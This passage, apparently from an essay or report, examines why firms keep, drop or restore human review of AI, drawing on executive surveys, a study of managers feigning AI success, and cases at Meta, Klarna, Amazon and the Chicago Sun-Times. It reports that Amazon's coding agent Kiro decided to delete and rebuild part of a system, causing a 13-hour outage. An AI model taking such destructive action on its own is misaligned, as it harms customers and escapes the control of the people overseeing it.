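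Firms are also making particular people answerable for AI. In KPMG's second-quarter survey of technology companies, 61 per cent said that a named top executive is accountable for AI-made or AI-assisted decisions, and another 25 per cent said that the chief executive or executive committee is. Only 5 per cent said that several roles or teams share accountability. The Datatech Times' *KPMG* (2026) reports lower figures across industries for the third quarter, with 54 per cent of organisations worldwide and 64 per cent in the UK placing accountability at the top level.

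A named executive can't easily spread the blame among colleagues, so may find the example of competitors more valuable as an excuse, or may equally insist on human review. Responsibility may also be less clear in practice than these arrangements suggest, since 37 per cent of the decision-makers in the Vanson Bourne survey said that AI had confused who owns a decision.

Some executives may favour removing human review simply because they trust AI, not to protect their reputations. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports an August survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, of 5,002 American office workers who use AI. Of the 503 executives, 32.8 per cent said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees who manage nobody. The survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important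 decisions.

### Managers who pretend that the AI worked

Executives may be confident in AI partly because their own staff overstate how well it works. The sociologist Diana Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from the spring of 2025. In *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026), she describes managers who adopt AI of little value because their superiors want it. Some pretend that an AI tool wrote an error-free draft when it failed to produce a single coherent one. Some post on LinkedIn about their exciting uses of AI. They told her they felt pressure to do whatever it took to keep their jobs because the job market was so weak.

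This is direct evidence that career concerns affect how managers deal with AI. However, Enriquez doesn't say how many of the 50 behaved this way, and the managers who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated. She also cites a survey reported by The Wall Street Journal in which senior executives rated generative AI as far more effective than workers did. That fits her account, but executives could be too optimistic even if no one deceived them.

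Stratton's theory predicts that middle managers will avoid risky projects because they gain little from success. The managers Enriquez describes managed to look enthusiastic while still doing the work themselves. This can be worse for the firm than open resistance because it hides how much human oversight the system still receives.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 letters to customers and makes serious mistakes in 40. The staff quietly correct 30 and report all 1,000 letters as the system's work. An executive who sees only ten mistakes may decide that the staff are unnecessary, but dismissing them would raise the number of mistakes reaching customers from 10 to 40. As the tipping model showed, an executive who thinks failure is unlikely enough doesn't need many peers to share the blame. Managers who exaggerate the system's success can therefore lead a firm to remove human review even when it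 isn't copying other firms.

The executive can also make the opposite mistake. When staff approve AI output without reading it, the firm has less oversight than the executive believes, and dismissing the reviewers would change very little.

### Firms that dropped review or brought it back

A firm has little reason to announce that it has stopped checking its AI system, and even less to say that it did so because competitors had. There are therefore few public cases, and most are only roughly comparable.

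When Meta ended its use of independent fact-checkers in the United States in January 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, pointed to a competitor. He said X had shown that users could do the job by adding notes to misleading posts. Meta's fact-checkers had reviewed what people wrote rather than decisions made by a machine. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he did not need an excuse to give the board. A firm may cite a competitor to explain what it learned or to answer critics, even if nobody there fears for their job.

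OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax some requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and then announce the decision. The rule covers safeguards in general, not human review in particular, but it is a rare public statement that a firm's caution may depend on what its peers do.

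Firms that restored or added review are easier to find. In September 2025 Kelly Monahan, who runs the research institute of the freelance marketplace Upwork, told Fortune (2025) that "the humans are coming back into the loop". Upwork earns money when companies hire people, so it has an interest in this being true. The payments company Klarna, a well-known example, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and he began recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski, a co-founder with a large shareholding, was still in charge when Klarna listed its shares in New York in September 2025.

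Amazon's case is closer to the decision about review. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to delete and rebuild part of a system the previous December. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that cloud customers in mainland China use to track their costs. Amazon called it user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon publicly blamed a person's use of the tool, much as Elish would predict, but did not mention dismissing anyone.

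In May 2025, two American newspapers, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce it for King Features, a company that supplies articles to many newspapers. Nobody in the *Sun-Times* newsroom had checked the list, because the paper assumed that King Features had. King Features stopped working with the writer, and the *Sun-Times* said it would require its own editors to check such material in future. Melissa Bell, who ran the *Sun-Times*' parent company, apologised and kept her job.

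Of these cases, this one comes closest to a failure shared by firms with the same supplier, and the executives did escape the worst of the blame. But the writer admitted that he had not checked the AI's work, so he would probably have lost the job even if only one newspaper had printed the list. An embarrassing list of books also gives a board little reason to dismiss anyone. The failures at Klarna and Amazon were far milder than the Cruise crash that preceded Kyle Vogt's resignation.
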